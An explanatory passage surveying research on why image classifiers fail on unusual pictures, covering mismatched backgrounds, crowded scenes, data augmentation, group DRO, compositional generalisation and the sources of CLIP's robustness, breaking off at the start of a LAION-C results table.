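Other measures of similarity gave different results. When the team compared the pictures of two classes directly, using features from DINOv2 (one of those three networks), accuracy first fell with distance and then recovered, ending about two points higher than it began. Accuracy didn't decline steadily with distances based on class names, or on the number of steps between classes in the WordNet dictionary, either. The paper's title uses the term "semantic distance", but the finding holds for a narrower quantity, how differently classifiers weight their features for two labels. Nobody has yet checked whether this quantity matches people's sense of which things belong together.

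The other main limitation is that the objects were pasted into the scenes. Small objects, odd positions and visible edges could all cause errors, but none of them varied much with distance, and the decline was almost the same after allowing for the edges. The researchers could not rule out that particular pairs look wrong for other reasons, such as an object lit from the left in a scene lit from the right.

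### When a transformer finds the object and then loses it

A network may misclassify an object on a mismatched background either because it never detects the object or because it detects it but gives more weight to the background. Bersch and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes in a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, using 75,000 of the pasted pictures.

This network's final layer normally reads only the class token, which summarizes the picture. The researchers applied this layer to each of the 196 patches, a technique known as the logit lens, to see which label each patch supported. When the network's answer was wrong, they called the case "found but lost" if at least 20 patches supported the object's label, and "no detection" if fewer did.

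| Outcome | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| Correct | 57.2% |
| Found but lost | 14.1% |
| No detection | 28.7% |

So about a third of the errors were found-but-lost cases. Their share changed only modestly as the background became less suitable, and cases of no detection accounted for most of the fall in accuracy. The loss of evidence in the summary is therefore a real type of error in this network but explains little of the main result. (A patch counted only if it supported exactly the right label, so some "undetected" objects may have registered as something closely related.)

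The pasted objects cover about a tenth of the picture, or roughly 20 patches. In clear successes, the object's label spread from patch to patch into the background until an average of 142 patches supported it. In the found-but-lost cases, the spread stopped at about 54 patches. The right label was still among the network's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases, and was typically second.

In the last layer, the patches moved further towards the object while the class token moved away from it. The selection of cases exaggerates this contrast. The researchers chose pictures in which the final answer was wrong and the final patches were right, so the two were bound to differ at the end. They found the same kind of error in 14.9% of pictures with a transformer that has no class token and averages its patches instead. The weakness therefore seems to lie in combining the patches, whichever way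 the network does it.

If the evidence is still there, a program should be able to recover it. Bersch and colleagues observed that the patches supporting a lost object usually form a tight cluster, while those supporting the wrong answer are scattered. They measured the spread of a label $c$ as the average distance of its supporting patches $P_c$ from their centre:

$$\text{spread}(c) = \frac{1}{|P_c|}\sum_{p \in P_c} \lVert x_p - \bar{x}_c \rVert$$

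Here $x_p$ is the position of patch $p$ on the grid and $\bar{x}_c$ is the centre of the cluster. The rule replaces the network's answer with its second choice if the second choice is more compact by more than one patch width, the two scores are within 1 of each other, and the two classes are far apart ($D > 0.5$ on the averaged scale). The last condition prevents swaps between near-identical labels.

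The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost cases and 428 other errors but made 456 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 5.7 points. This figure is optimistic because the team chose the thresholds on the same pictures. Applied unchanged to four other transformers, the rule gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points. In the smallest, it turned more correct answers wrong than it recovered lost objects, and the total improved only because it also happened to correct other errors. The researchers present the rule as a way to diagnose the problem and don't propose it for practical use.

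### Several objects in one picture

Mismatched backgrounds and competing objects need separate tests, although real scenes often combine them. If a classifier labels a picture of a penguin in a kitchen "refrigerator", the label is wrong when no refrigerator is visible, but when there is one, the label names an object that is in the picture.

ImageNet gives each picture a single label, even if the picture shows several kinds of object. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reproduces a picture labelled "computer mouse" that also shows objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) had people label the objects in 10,000 validation pictures and found that more than a fifth contained several classes. Accuracy on those pictures was about 10 points lower than usual, but the drop almost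 disappeared when the researchers accepted the label of any object in the picture. Later work also found that much of the problem is in the scoring. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) attributes up to 60% of a model's apparent errors to missing labels.

Networks have also learned which object ImageNet's labels tend to refer to. In nearly a third of the pictures with several objects, most people chose a different main object from the one in the official label. On these pictures, the networks still gave the official label much more often than a random choice among the objects would. For instance, they answered "pickelhaube" (a spiked helmet) when people considered the military uniform the main object. This habit improves accuracy on ImageNet but may be useless elsewhere.

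The same pattern holds for recent models. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures, marking every object that stands out at first sight. A third of the pictures now have several labels. When any of a picture's labels counted as correct, the ten models tested did about as well on pictures with several labels as on pictures with one. The differences ranged from DINOv3, which did 3.7 points worse on pictures with several labels, to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, which did 3.1 points better. GPT-5.4 scored 77.2% and 77.9% on the two groups.

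A classifier has five chances to be right on a picture with five acceptable labels, so equal scores don't mean that crowded pictures are equally easy. Volkov and colleagues therefore also tested models on regions cut out to contain exactly one labelled object, with as much of its surroundings as possible. All eight models tested were 10 to 14 points less accurate on these regions than on whole pictures. The accuracy of the best model, EVA-02, fell from 91.4% to 77.8%. Giving credit for naming any one object evidently hides many others that the model can't name, although the loss of some context may also have made the cut-outs harder.

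Crowding can also weaken the evidence for each object. CLIP compares a single summary of the picture with each label. Suppose, as a simplification, that the summary is an equal mixture of $k$ objects whose labels point in unrelated directions. Its similarity to each label is then

$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

which is 1 for one object, 0.5 for four and 0.35 for eight. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports a decline of this kind, and with more than six to eight objects, CLIP's summary was no closer to their labels than the summary of random noise was. In practice the mixture isn't equal. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) breaks the summary down into a weighted list of concepts, and "dog" dropped out of the top of that list when the dog moved from the centre of the picture to the edge.

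CLIP's summary of an image does keep some information about individual objects. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), a simple classifier that read the attributes of particular objects from this summary was right about 90% of the time when the scene had two objects and about 60% of the time when it had many, which is still well above chance.

Adding an object to a picture can even change how a program identifies the objects around it. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. An object detector missed the elephant in many positions and labelled it a chair in one. In some positions, the detector also stopped detecting a cup or a book that the elephant didn't touch.

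Such effects at a distance were real but uncommon. Across 29 pictures, a pasted object noticeably changed the detection of the original objects in 20.6% of positions, and in 4.5% of the positions where it covered none of them. Some of these changes may also arise because detectors, unlike classifiers, discard overlapping boxes, so losing one box can bring back another.

Another example from the same paper suggests that pixels outside an object can cause errors in detectors and classifiers alike. A detector labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". Blanking everything outside the box around the cat didn't change the label, but when the researchers also blanked the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat, the label changed to "cat". Then they filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label became "dog".

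## How far does adding varied training data help?

If a classifier fails on pictures that were rare or missing in training, the obvious remedy is to add such pictures. What an added picture does depends on everything else in it. The table lists what five added pictures would do to the small penguin detector from earlier, whose score is −2, plus 3 for the belly pattern, 1 for the body outline and 2 for ice. (All five pictures are invented, and training multiplies every change by the same small step size.)

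| Added picture | Probability of "penguin" | Change in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Penguin from behind, on ice | 0.73 | outline +0.27, ice +0.27 |
| Penguin from behind, indoors | 0.27 | outline +0.73 |
| Penguin in a sweater, indoors | 0.27 | outline +0.73 |
| Penguin from the front, indoors | 0.88 | belly +0.12, outline +0.12 |
| Ice floe without a penguin | 0.50 | ice −0.50 |

Back views taken on ice raise the ice weight as much as the outline weight, so adding many of them would strengthen the shortcut of relying on ice. Back views taken indoors raise only the outline weight, and they raise it almost three times as much as those taken on ice.

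Varied training data can therefore break the link between a shortcut and the label, as the empty ice floe does by lowering the weight the classifier gives to ice. It can also fill gaps in the training set. Once the set has both front and back views, a side view lies between known cases instead of beyond them.

Two experiments described earlier broke the link between a cue and the correct label across a whole training set. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in random styles, so that texture no longer helped identify the object, and Xiao and colleagues shuffled the backgrounds. Both changed what the networks relied on, but the researchers had to know which cue to disrupt.

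### Altered copies of the same photographs

Data augmentation, which means making altered copies of training images, is the easiest way to add variety. Standard ImageNet training flips photographs from left to right at random and uses random crops, enlarged to full size. Flipping a photograph of a penguin makes it face the other way, and cropping can make it appear closer to the camera, off centre or partly outside the frame.

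Cutout blanks out a square at a random position, which imitates a plain covering. CutMix fills the hole with a piece of another training picture and mixes the two labels:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M)\odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda\, y_A + (1-\lambda)\, y_B$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where a pixel comes from picture $A$ and 0 where it comes from picture $B$, and $\lambda$ is the share of the area that comes from $A$. If a piece of a sweater photograph covers 30% of a penguin photograph, the target becomes 70% "penguin" and 30% "sweater". Pasting in part of another photograph imitates clutter and patterned coverings better than a blank square does. But this method also teaches the network to split its answer in proportion to area, which would favour "sweater" when the sweater covers most of the bird.

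AugMix sends each photograph through several short chains of simple changes, such as tilting it or reducing the number of colours, and blends the results with the original. An extra term in the loss penalises the network for giving different answers to different versions of the same photograph. The blended images look more like photographs that were badly lit or poorly recorded than like photographs of an object in an unusual state.

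None of these methods can produce a back view. Rotating a flat photograph by 180 degrees puts the penguin on its head with its belly still showing. Every altered copy is made from the original's pixels, and a front view doesn't record what the back looks like. This fits Abbas and Deny's comparison, in which the winning network had trained on tilted copies and handled tilted pictures better than objects turned out of plane. The methods also don't wrap a covering around a body, as a sweater does.

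*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured the gains from augmentation as part of a comparison of 26 methods. The controlled tests used five datasets of simple shapes, toys, faces and clothes, and the team created the shifts by choosing which pictures to train on. The real-world tests used pictures from wildlife cameras, satellites and tissue slides. The table gives average accuracy for ResNet-18, trained from scratch or pretrained on ImageNet. RandAugment picks its image changes at random, and AutoAugment uses changes that an automatic search found to work well.

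| Augmentation | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Standard crops and flips | 69.3% | 80.6% | 48.8% | 66.5% |
| AugMix | 69.0% | 83.2% | 52.0% | 68.1% |
| RandAugment | 71.5% | 85.3% | 51.9% | 68.3% |
| AutoAugment | 69.7% | 85.9% | 52.2% | 70.3% |

On the controlled datasets, augmentation added 7 to 9 points to a network trained from scratch. Without pretraining, all four augmented versions scored below the plain network on the real-world datasets, three of them by no more than the margin of error. With pretraining, augmentation added 5 to 9 points there. The paper concludes that augmentation works best on both kinds of data, but for real-world data this holds only after pretraining. Even then, a pretrained vision transformer without augmentation scored 70.9%,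 slightly more than the best augmented ResNet-18. Pretraining alone added 19 points on the controlled datasets, about twice as much as any augmentation.

### Pictures made from 3D models

A renderer can supply the back view because a 3D model includes the surfaces that a front photograph doesn't show. Alcorn and colleagues used their 30 objects to test whether training on rendered pictures helps. For each object, they collected 1,350 renderings in poses that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled. They trained an AlexNet on 1,300 of each object's renderings plus the usual ImageNet photographs. They tested it on a million random poses of each object, and on random poses of seven new objects from the same classes as seven of the originals.

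On the original objects, the typical error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On the new ones it fell from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned to recognise thirty particular objects from almost any side, but that knowledge barely transferred to other objects of the same class. (Confident errors on the new objects did become less common, falling from 48.2% to 33.3%.)

The set-up made it easy for the network to learn the objects without learning how they look in three dimensions. The team gave the renderings 30 extra classes of their own, all with the same grey background. As the paper points out, the network could use the grey to tell renderings from photographs, and then use any simple feature that separates the 30 objects, even one that other objects of the same class might lack. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many poses of one object don't teach a network about a class,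 but little evidence about the effect of training on hundreds of objects per class. Alcorn and colleagues expected that to help, but could not test it because no suitable public collection of 3D models existed.

Text-to-image generators could avoid the need for 3D models, since a user can ask for a picture of a penguin from behind. Jeon and colleagues suggest using controllable generators to cover combinations for which photographs are scarce. But a generator also learns from existing pictures. If few of them show a penguin's back, it may draw the back wrongly, and the classifier will then train on the mistake.

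### New photographs of rare conditions

Photographs avoid the artificial backgrounds and possible drawing errors, but someone has to take them. ObjectNet's rules forbid training on its photographs of household objects in random poses, but Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to see how much such training would help. They took a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, retrained only its last layer on part of ObjectNet, and tested it on the rest.

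| ObjectNet photographs per class | Accuracy, 113 classes shared with ImageNet | Accuracy, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

The first eight photographs per class added 10 points, the next eight added 6, and another 48 added only 5. Some of the first gain may also come from retraining the last layer on 113 classes, which reduced the number of possible labels from 1,000. Even with 64 photographs per class, half of the answers were wrong.

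Barbu and colleagues conclude that seeing these images doesn't easily teach a network the properties of the objects. But they retrained only the last layer, which limited what the network could learn. Retraining that layer changes how much each feature counts towards a label but leaves the features themselves as they were after ImageNet training. If a teapot seen from above produces much the same features as a plate, a new last layer can't separate the two. Retraining the whole network might have helped more, but they did not report that test.

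Which photographs to take matters as well. More pictures from the same ten wildlife cameras had hardly helped Beery and colleagues at new locations. *Trainspotting* (2026) reports a similar result for a related task, the reconstruction of objects in 3D from photographs people have taken. A model trained only on objects that stay in one place was less accurate on new objects than a model trained on a random selection half the size, which included objects photographed in different surroundings. (The same reasoning lies behind training medical classifiers on scans from several hospitals.)

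### Giving more weight to rare pictures

Sometimes the training set already contains the rare pictures, but too few of them to affect the average loss much, like the one sweater photograph in a thousand in the earlier example. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average over all pictures with the average over whichever group has the highest loss:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{P}_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

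Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\ell$ for the loss and $\hat{P}_g$ for the training pictures in group $g$. If the sweater photograph forms its own group, the quantity to reduce is its loss of 1.31, and better scores on the typical photographs no longer lower that quantity. In practice, the training procedure gives each group a weight and raises the weight of groups whose loss is high.

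Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to test the method. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. The label is "waterbird" or "landbird" and the background shows water or land, which makes four groups. Most birds have the matching background. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 in several ways:

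| Training | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

(They started from an existing network. This probably explains why even ordinary training beat the 32.9% that was the best discriminative result in Li and colleagues' comparison, where every network started from scratch.)

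With standard settings, the network fits every training picture, including the 56 rare ones. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has little left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues say that group DRO does no better than ordinary training in this situation. This held on CelebA, the hair-colour task, where both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group, but on Waterbirds group DRO scored 17 points higher.

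The large gains came when the researchers prevented the network from fitting every training picture, either by making the penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger than usual or by stopping training early. The network then misclassifies some training pictures, and the training objective affects which ones. With the strong penalty, a network trained the ordinary way correctly classified only 35.7% of the training pictures in its worst group, compared with 97.5% for one trained with group DRO. Average test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point with the penalty and by about four points with early stopping.

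Extra weight doesn't add information, however, and 56 pictures can show only a limited number of kinds of waterbird. In the penalised group DRO network, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on the test pictures than on the training pictures, compared with a difference of 1 point in the largest group. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of pictures in the group and $C$ is a constant to be tuned. The amount added for a group of 56 is then ten times the amount added for a group of 5,600.

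The method also needs a group label for every training picture, so it can't help with a kind of picture that nobody thought of or that the training set lacks.

Group DRO made less difference in Jeon and colleagues' broader comparison, which covered more problems than a single background cue. With pretraining, group DRO scored 81.2% on the controlled datasets and 64.4% on the real-world ones, compared with 81.5% and 61.6% for the plain network. Every augmentation method scored higher than group DRO on the real-world datasets.

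### When several things are unusual at once

A penguin wearing a sweater with its back to the camera combines two problems. In the training data, knitted texture may be a cue for "sweater", and back views may be missing. Jeon and colleagues designed controlled tests for such combinations, distinguishing three kinds of shift. A spurious correlation creates a shortcut, for example when colour matches shape in 99% of the training pictures. In a low data drift, some values of a property are rare in training, and in an unseen data shift they are absent. The tests also varied viewpoint, using a dataset of toys seen from different angles.

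More shifts generally meant lower accuracy, but their effects did not simply add up. Rare and missing values together lowered accuracy more than either did alone. A spurious correlation alone lowered it more than those two combined, and adding either of them to the correlation hardly lowered it further. This differs from Abbas and Deny's finding that errors from rotation and size multiply, possibly because neither rotation nor size is a shortcut for a wrong label. A strong correlation may also leave accuracy so low that a second shift cannot reduce it much further.

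If the pattern holds for the penguin, pictures that break the link between knitting and the label "sweater" should be added first. A thousand photographs of penguins without sweaters, seen from behind, would leave that link as strong as before. The evidence is limited, though, because Jeon and colleagues compared shifts mainly on two datasets, one of coloured shapes and one of faces. Only these had enough pictures to keep the training sets the same size.

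They also found that a method that helps with one kind of shift tends to help with the others, even if it was designed for only one. This is useful when the kind of shift can't be predicted, but the finding is about methods rather than pictures.

### When does variety carry over to new cases?

Alcorn and colleagues' network recognised the objects it was trained on and little else. Other experiments have had better results when the test pictures combined things that had appeared separately in the training data. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) asked whether a network trained on one car model from the front and another from the side can recognise the first model from the side.

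They arranged each dataset as a grid with one row per category and one column per viewpoint. One dataset contained computer-generated street scenes with five car models, and another contained photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. They set aside one cell in every row and column for testing, then trained networks on more and more of the remaining cells while keeping the total number of images fixed. The networks had to name both the category and the viewpoint, and the main score combined the two.

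As the number of training combinations grew, accuracy on unseen combinations rose substantially. Accuracy on new images of the trained combinations fell somewhat, because the task was more varied and each combination had fewer pictures. An ordinary test set, drawn from the trained combinations, would therefore favour the less varied training data. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) reports the same trade-off across several datasets and types of network.

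The number of images stayed the same, so it can't explain the gain. Madan and colleagues had chosen that number by adding images until accuracy on the unseen combinations stopped rising.

Extra cells might still help merely by bringing the training views closer to the test views. To check, the team started with the viewpoints nearest to the unseen ones and added more distant ones step by step, and accuracy still rose. They also trained networks on views of cars from the front round to the side, then tested them on views from the side round to the back, which is the closest any experiment here comes to showing a network a penguin from behind. The networks that had trained on more combinations did better.

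The explanation they propose concerns individual units in the network. A useful unit responds strongly to one category and about equally from every side. They measure this as

$$\Gamma = \sqrt{S \cdot I}, \qquad S = \frac{\hat{a}-\bar{a}}{\hat{a}+\bar{a}}, \qquad I = 1-(a_{\max}-a_{\min})$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the unit's average response to its preferred category, $\bar{a}$ is its average response to the other categories, and $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are its strongest and weakest responses to the preferred category across viewpoints. Take an invented unit that responds at 0.9 to penguins from the front, 0.7 to penguins from behind and 0.2 to everything else. Its score is 0.69. For a unit that responds at 1.0 to the front, 0.2 to the back and 0.2 to everything else, the score is only 0.32. In the experiments, the typical score rose along with accuracy on unseen combinations. This fits the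 explanation but doesn't prove it.

Training separate networks for category and viewpoint worked far better on unseen combinations of the two than training one network for both, even when the separate networks together had an eighth as many units. Ordinary image classifiers share the advantage of separate training, because they only have to name the category and can discard the viewpoint.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on different shares of the possible combinations of two image properties, such as shape and colour, and tested it on the remaining combinations. When it had trained on less than about 10% of the combinations, it did no better than guessing. With 25 to 75% it reached 60 to 80% accuracy, and with more than 75% it exceeded 90% on most of the datasets.

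They also report that even with four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy was 60 to 80% lower on unseen combinations than on seen ones. But each shape in this test came in only one colour, so shape and colour matched perfectly, and no number of such pictures could have taught the network to tell them apart. Madan and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence that variety matters more than quantity.

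Training on three quarters of all combinations is feasible for shapes and colours but hardly for photographs. Ten viewpoints, ten kinds of covering and ten backgrounds already make 1,000 combinations for each class. Uselis and colleagues show mathematically that far fewer would do if the network's features were additive, meaning that the features of a combination are the sum of a part for each property. Two combinations per value are then enough (provided that the parts are sufficiently independent). In that case, photographs of dogs could teach a network about dressed penguins:

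$$u_{\text{dressed penguin}} = u_{\text{bare penguin}} + u_{\text{dressed dog}} - u_{\text{bare dog}}$$

In experiments, features became strongly additive only when the training set already covered most combinations. Networks pretrained on large collections had partly additive features, so it is unclear how much training on billions of web images can achieve.

Studies of related tasks suggest that handling unfamiliar viewpoints takes especially large amounts of training data. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), increasing the number of training environments from 100 to 10,000 raised a robot's success rate with unfamiliar camera angles from 0.27 to 0.43, or about 0.08 for each tenfold increase. The paper suggests that handling changes in lighting or distracting objects may take less data. In *Every9D-22M* (2026), a model that estimates an object's orientation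 was trained on photographs taken mostly from around the object's own height. Its estimates were within 30 degrees on 58.6% of similar photographs, but on only 4.2% of a dataset with other viewpoints.

Added viewpoints may also improve accuracy on those viewpoints without teaching the model anything more general. *MOO* (2026) tested models that recognise individual cows from cameras at different heights. Training on a wider range of heights made a model usable at more of them, but at many heights it was less accurate than a model trained for that height alone. Adding low views lowered accuracy on high ones. If the model had learned how the pattern on a cow's coat wraps around its body, training on one view should have improved its accuracy on others.

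The most promising additions for a dressed penguin seen from behind are therefore pictures that separate these properties: bare penguins and other birds from behind, in varied places, and many kinds of animal in sweaters, from several sides. A network might still learn each addition as a separate case, as the cattle model seems to have done. Madan and colleagues worked with rigid cars and toys, and they list objects that change shape among their open questions.

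## Do models trained on billions of web images still fail?

No one could photograph every combination of class, pose, covering and background, but people have posted many of them online. A collection of hundreds of millions of web pictures probably includes some penguins in sweaters and some penguins from behind. Models trained on such collections do much better than models trained on ImageNet on several tests of unusual photographs. Researchers disagree about why. The models may have learned something general about objects, or their training data may contain pictures like those in the tests.

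### Robustness apart from accuracy

A model that does well on unusual pictures may just be more accurate on pictures in general. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that separates robustness from general accuracy. They tested 204 ImageNet models and found that a model's accuracy on ordinary test pictures predicts its accuracy on pictures from a different distribution very well. For ordinary models on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in random poses, the fit had an $r^2$ of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect.

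The prediction is a straight line on a stretched scale:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = a\,\text{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here $x$ is the accuracy on ordinary pictures and $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy that an ordinary model with that score would have on the shifted ones. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the difference between its actual accuracy on the shifted pictures and this prediction:

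$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

In the paper's example, one model drops from 80% on ordinary pictures to 75% on shifted ones, and another drops from 90% to 76%. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = -0.6$, the line predicts 69% for the first model and 83% for the second, so their effective robustness is about +6 and −7 points. The second model is still slightly more accurate on the shifted pictures, but it does badly for a model that scores 90% on ordinary ones.

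By this measure, models improved little before 2021. Taori and colleagues tested 86 models with training methods or designs meant to make them robust, and most of these methods gave no effective robustness on unmodified photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but even then the best of the accurate models gained only 1 to 2 points. One network trained on 300 million images gained about a point, while another trained on the same images gained nothing.

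### What CLIP changed

CLIP, the vision-language model introduced at the start, broke this pattern. Radford and colleagues collected its 400 million image-text training pairs by searching for images whose accompanying text contained one of 500,000 words and phrases. They kept at most 20,000 pairs for each word or phrase, which prevented popular subjects from dominating the dataset.

Training uses batches of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each caption. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between picture $i$ and caption $j$. The loss for the pictures is

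$$L_{\text{pictures}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the softmax separates similar scores, and training adjusts it along with the weights. This is the usual cross-entropy loss, with the batch's captions in place of a fixed list of labels. Swapping pictures and captions gives a second loss, and training lowers the average of the two. Every batch contains over a billion wrong pairings. If it happens to include both "a penguin in a sweater" and "a dog in a sweater", the knitting alone can't match the pictures to their captions.

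In 2021 OpenAI compared CLIP with ordinary ImageNet models on seven sets of photographs and videos that differed from ImageNet's images. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these sets by up to 75%, far more than years of earlier work on robust training had.

Much of the advantage disappeared when Radford and colleagues fitted a new final classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, equal to about three years of progress in the field at the time. Average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly, and accuracy on ObjectNet fell by 3.8 points. The features were the same, so the extra ImageNet accuracy must have come from weighting them in ways that suit ImageNet's pictures and few others.

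Leaked test pictures were not the main cause of CLIP's results. The team searched the training data for near-copies and found that a typical test set had a 2.2% overlap, which rarely changed accuracy by more than a tenth of a percentage point. ObjectNet had no overlap because its pictures appeared after the team had assembled the training data. However, the training data could still include thousands of similar pictures, such as other chairs lying on their sides.

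### Captions or pictures?

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, and many people suspected that language made it robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes: the number of training images, the mix of images, captions during training, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss (the matching objective described above).

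To isolate the effect of the captions, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures from Flickr. They then trained one network on the pictures paired with this text, as CLIP was trained, and another of the same kind on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. Both had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

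They also tried the reverse, removing most of the language from YFCC-15M, a collection known to make CLIP models robust. It contains about 15 million Flickr photographs with English text. They started with a network trained on the photographs alone, by learning to match altered copies of the same picture. Then they searched the text for ImageNet class names to label 1.7 million photographs, and trained the network further on those.

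| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures alone, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second network had no language model at all and was nearly as accurate, with similar effective robustness.

The other causes also failed to explain the gain. Contrastive training on ImageNet's pictures gave little or no effective robustness. Training on random subsets of a collection had changed accuracy in earlier experiments but not effective robustness, so size alone wasn't the cause. Some text prompts did seem to make CLIP more robust, but only by making it less accurate. (A model that guesses at random is equally bad on every test, so it has no drop to explain. Fang and colleagues showed that mixing random guesses into CLIP's answers had the same effect as those prompts.)

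They concluded that the mix of training images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, by making it possible to train on a broad mix of images that nobody has labelled by hand. Later comparisons support this. In *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), the most robust models were CLIP models trained on any of six broad collections, the smallest of which had about 12 million pictures. CLIP models trained on ImageNet's pictures with captions typically lost more than half their accuracy under shift.

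The experiment with two kinds of label for the same pictures is strong evidence that captions themselves add little robustness. It is less clear what makes one mix of pictures better than another. Fang and colleagues credit diversity, but they compared whole collections, which can differ in many ways. Both collections came from Flickr, so the source can't explain the difference. The selection might, since ImageNet's pictures came from searches for one object at a time, whereas YFCC-15M accepted any photograph with English text. The YFCC models also classified fewer than 40% of ImageNet pictures correctly, about half of CLIP's score, so applying the result to CLIP requires some extrapolation.

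### Are the test pictures still unusual?

If the data are responsible for CLIP's success, there are two possible explanations. Varied pictures may teach a network features that work even in conditions missing from the training data, or the training data may be so large that few conditions are missing. Either would help with a penguin in a sweater, but only the first would help with something that doesn't appear on the web.

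Radford and colleagues found a case that supports the second reading. CLIP correctly classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, fewer than a simple classifier working directly on the pixels. The team searched CLIP's training data and found almost no similar images. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation, and called the hope that a large collection will cover everything "a naive assumption".

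One way to test this is to remove the relevant pictures and train again. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, used LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million web pictures with text. After removing duplicates, they removed more pictures, starting with those most similar to a test set, such as one of sketches, and trained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the least similar pictures or random ones.

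Similar training pictures therefore contribute to CLIP's scores, but this comparison doesn't show that they account for the whole gain. A picture can be similar to a sketch of a dog because it is a sketch or because it shows a dog, so removing similar pictures reduces the model's training on both sketches and dogs. A cleaner test would remove a whole style while keeping every class. Later work by the same group found that test sets defined by style overlap with LAION-400M.

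### Six distortions that are rare on the web

The opposite approach is to keep the training data unchanged and make test pictures that the web is unlikely to contain. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) did this in *LAION-C* because an older test, ImageNet-C, had become too easy. ImageNet-C consists of photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage, and the team readily found pictures with the same kinds of damage in LAION.

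They invented six distortions, each with five levels of intensity:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the photograph with a piece of another picture of about the same colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the photograph in short, bent strokes.
- Glitch shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates its colours.
- Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.
- Shapes covers the photograph with hundreds of circles, squares and stars.
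- Stickers covers it with small pieces of other photographs.

The team applied them to 4,368 ImageNet validation pictures in 16 broad categories, such as "bird", "boat" and "chair", which made 131,040 test images. They tested 58 vision models on these, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of 48,000.

Nineteen students took the same test in a dark laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over the five intensities. EVA-G and EVA-02 are large vision transformers whose training included predicting hidden parts of pictures. "ViT-L" is a vision transformer that started from OpenAI's CLIP.

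| | Mosaic | Lines | Glitch | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
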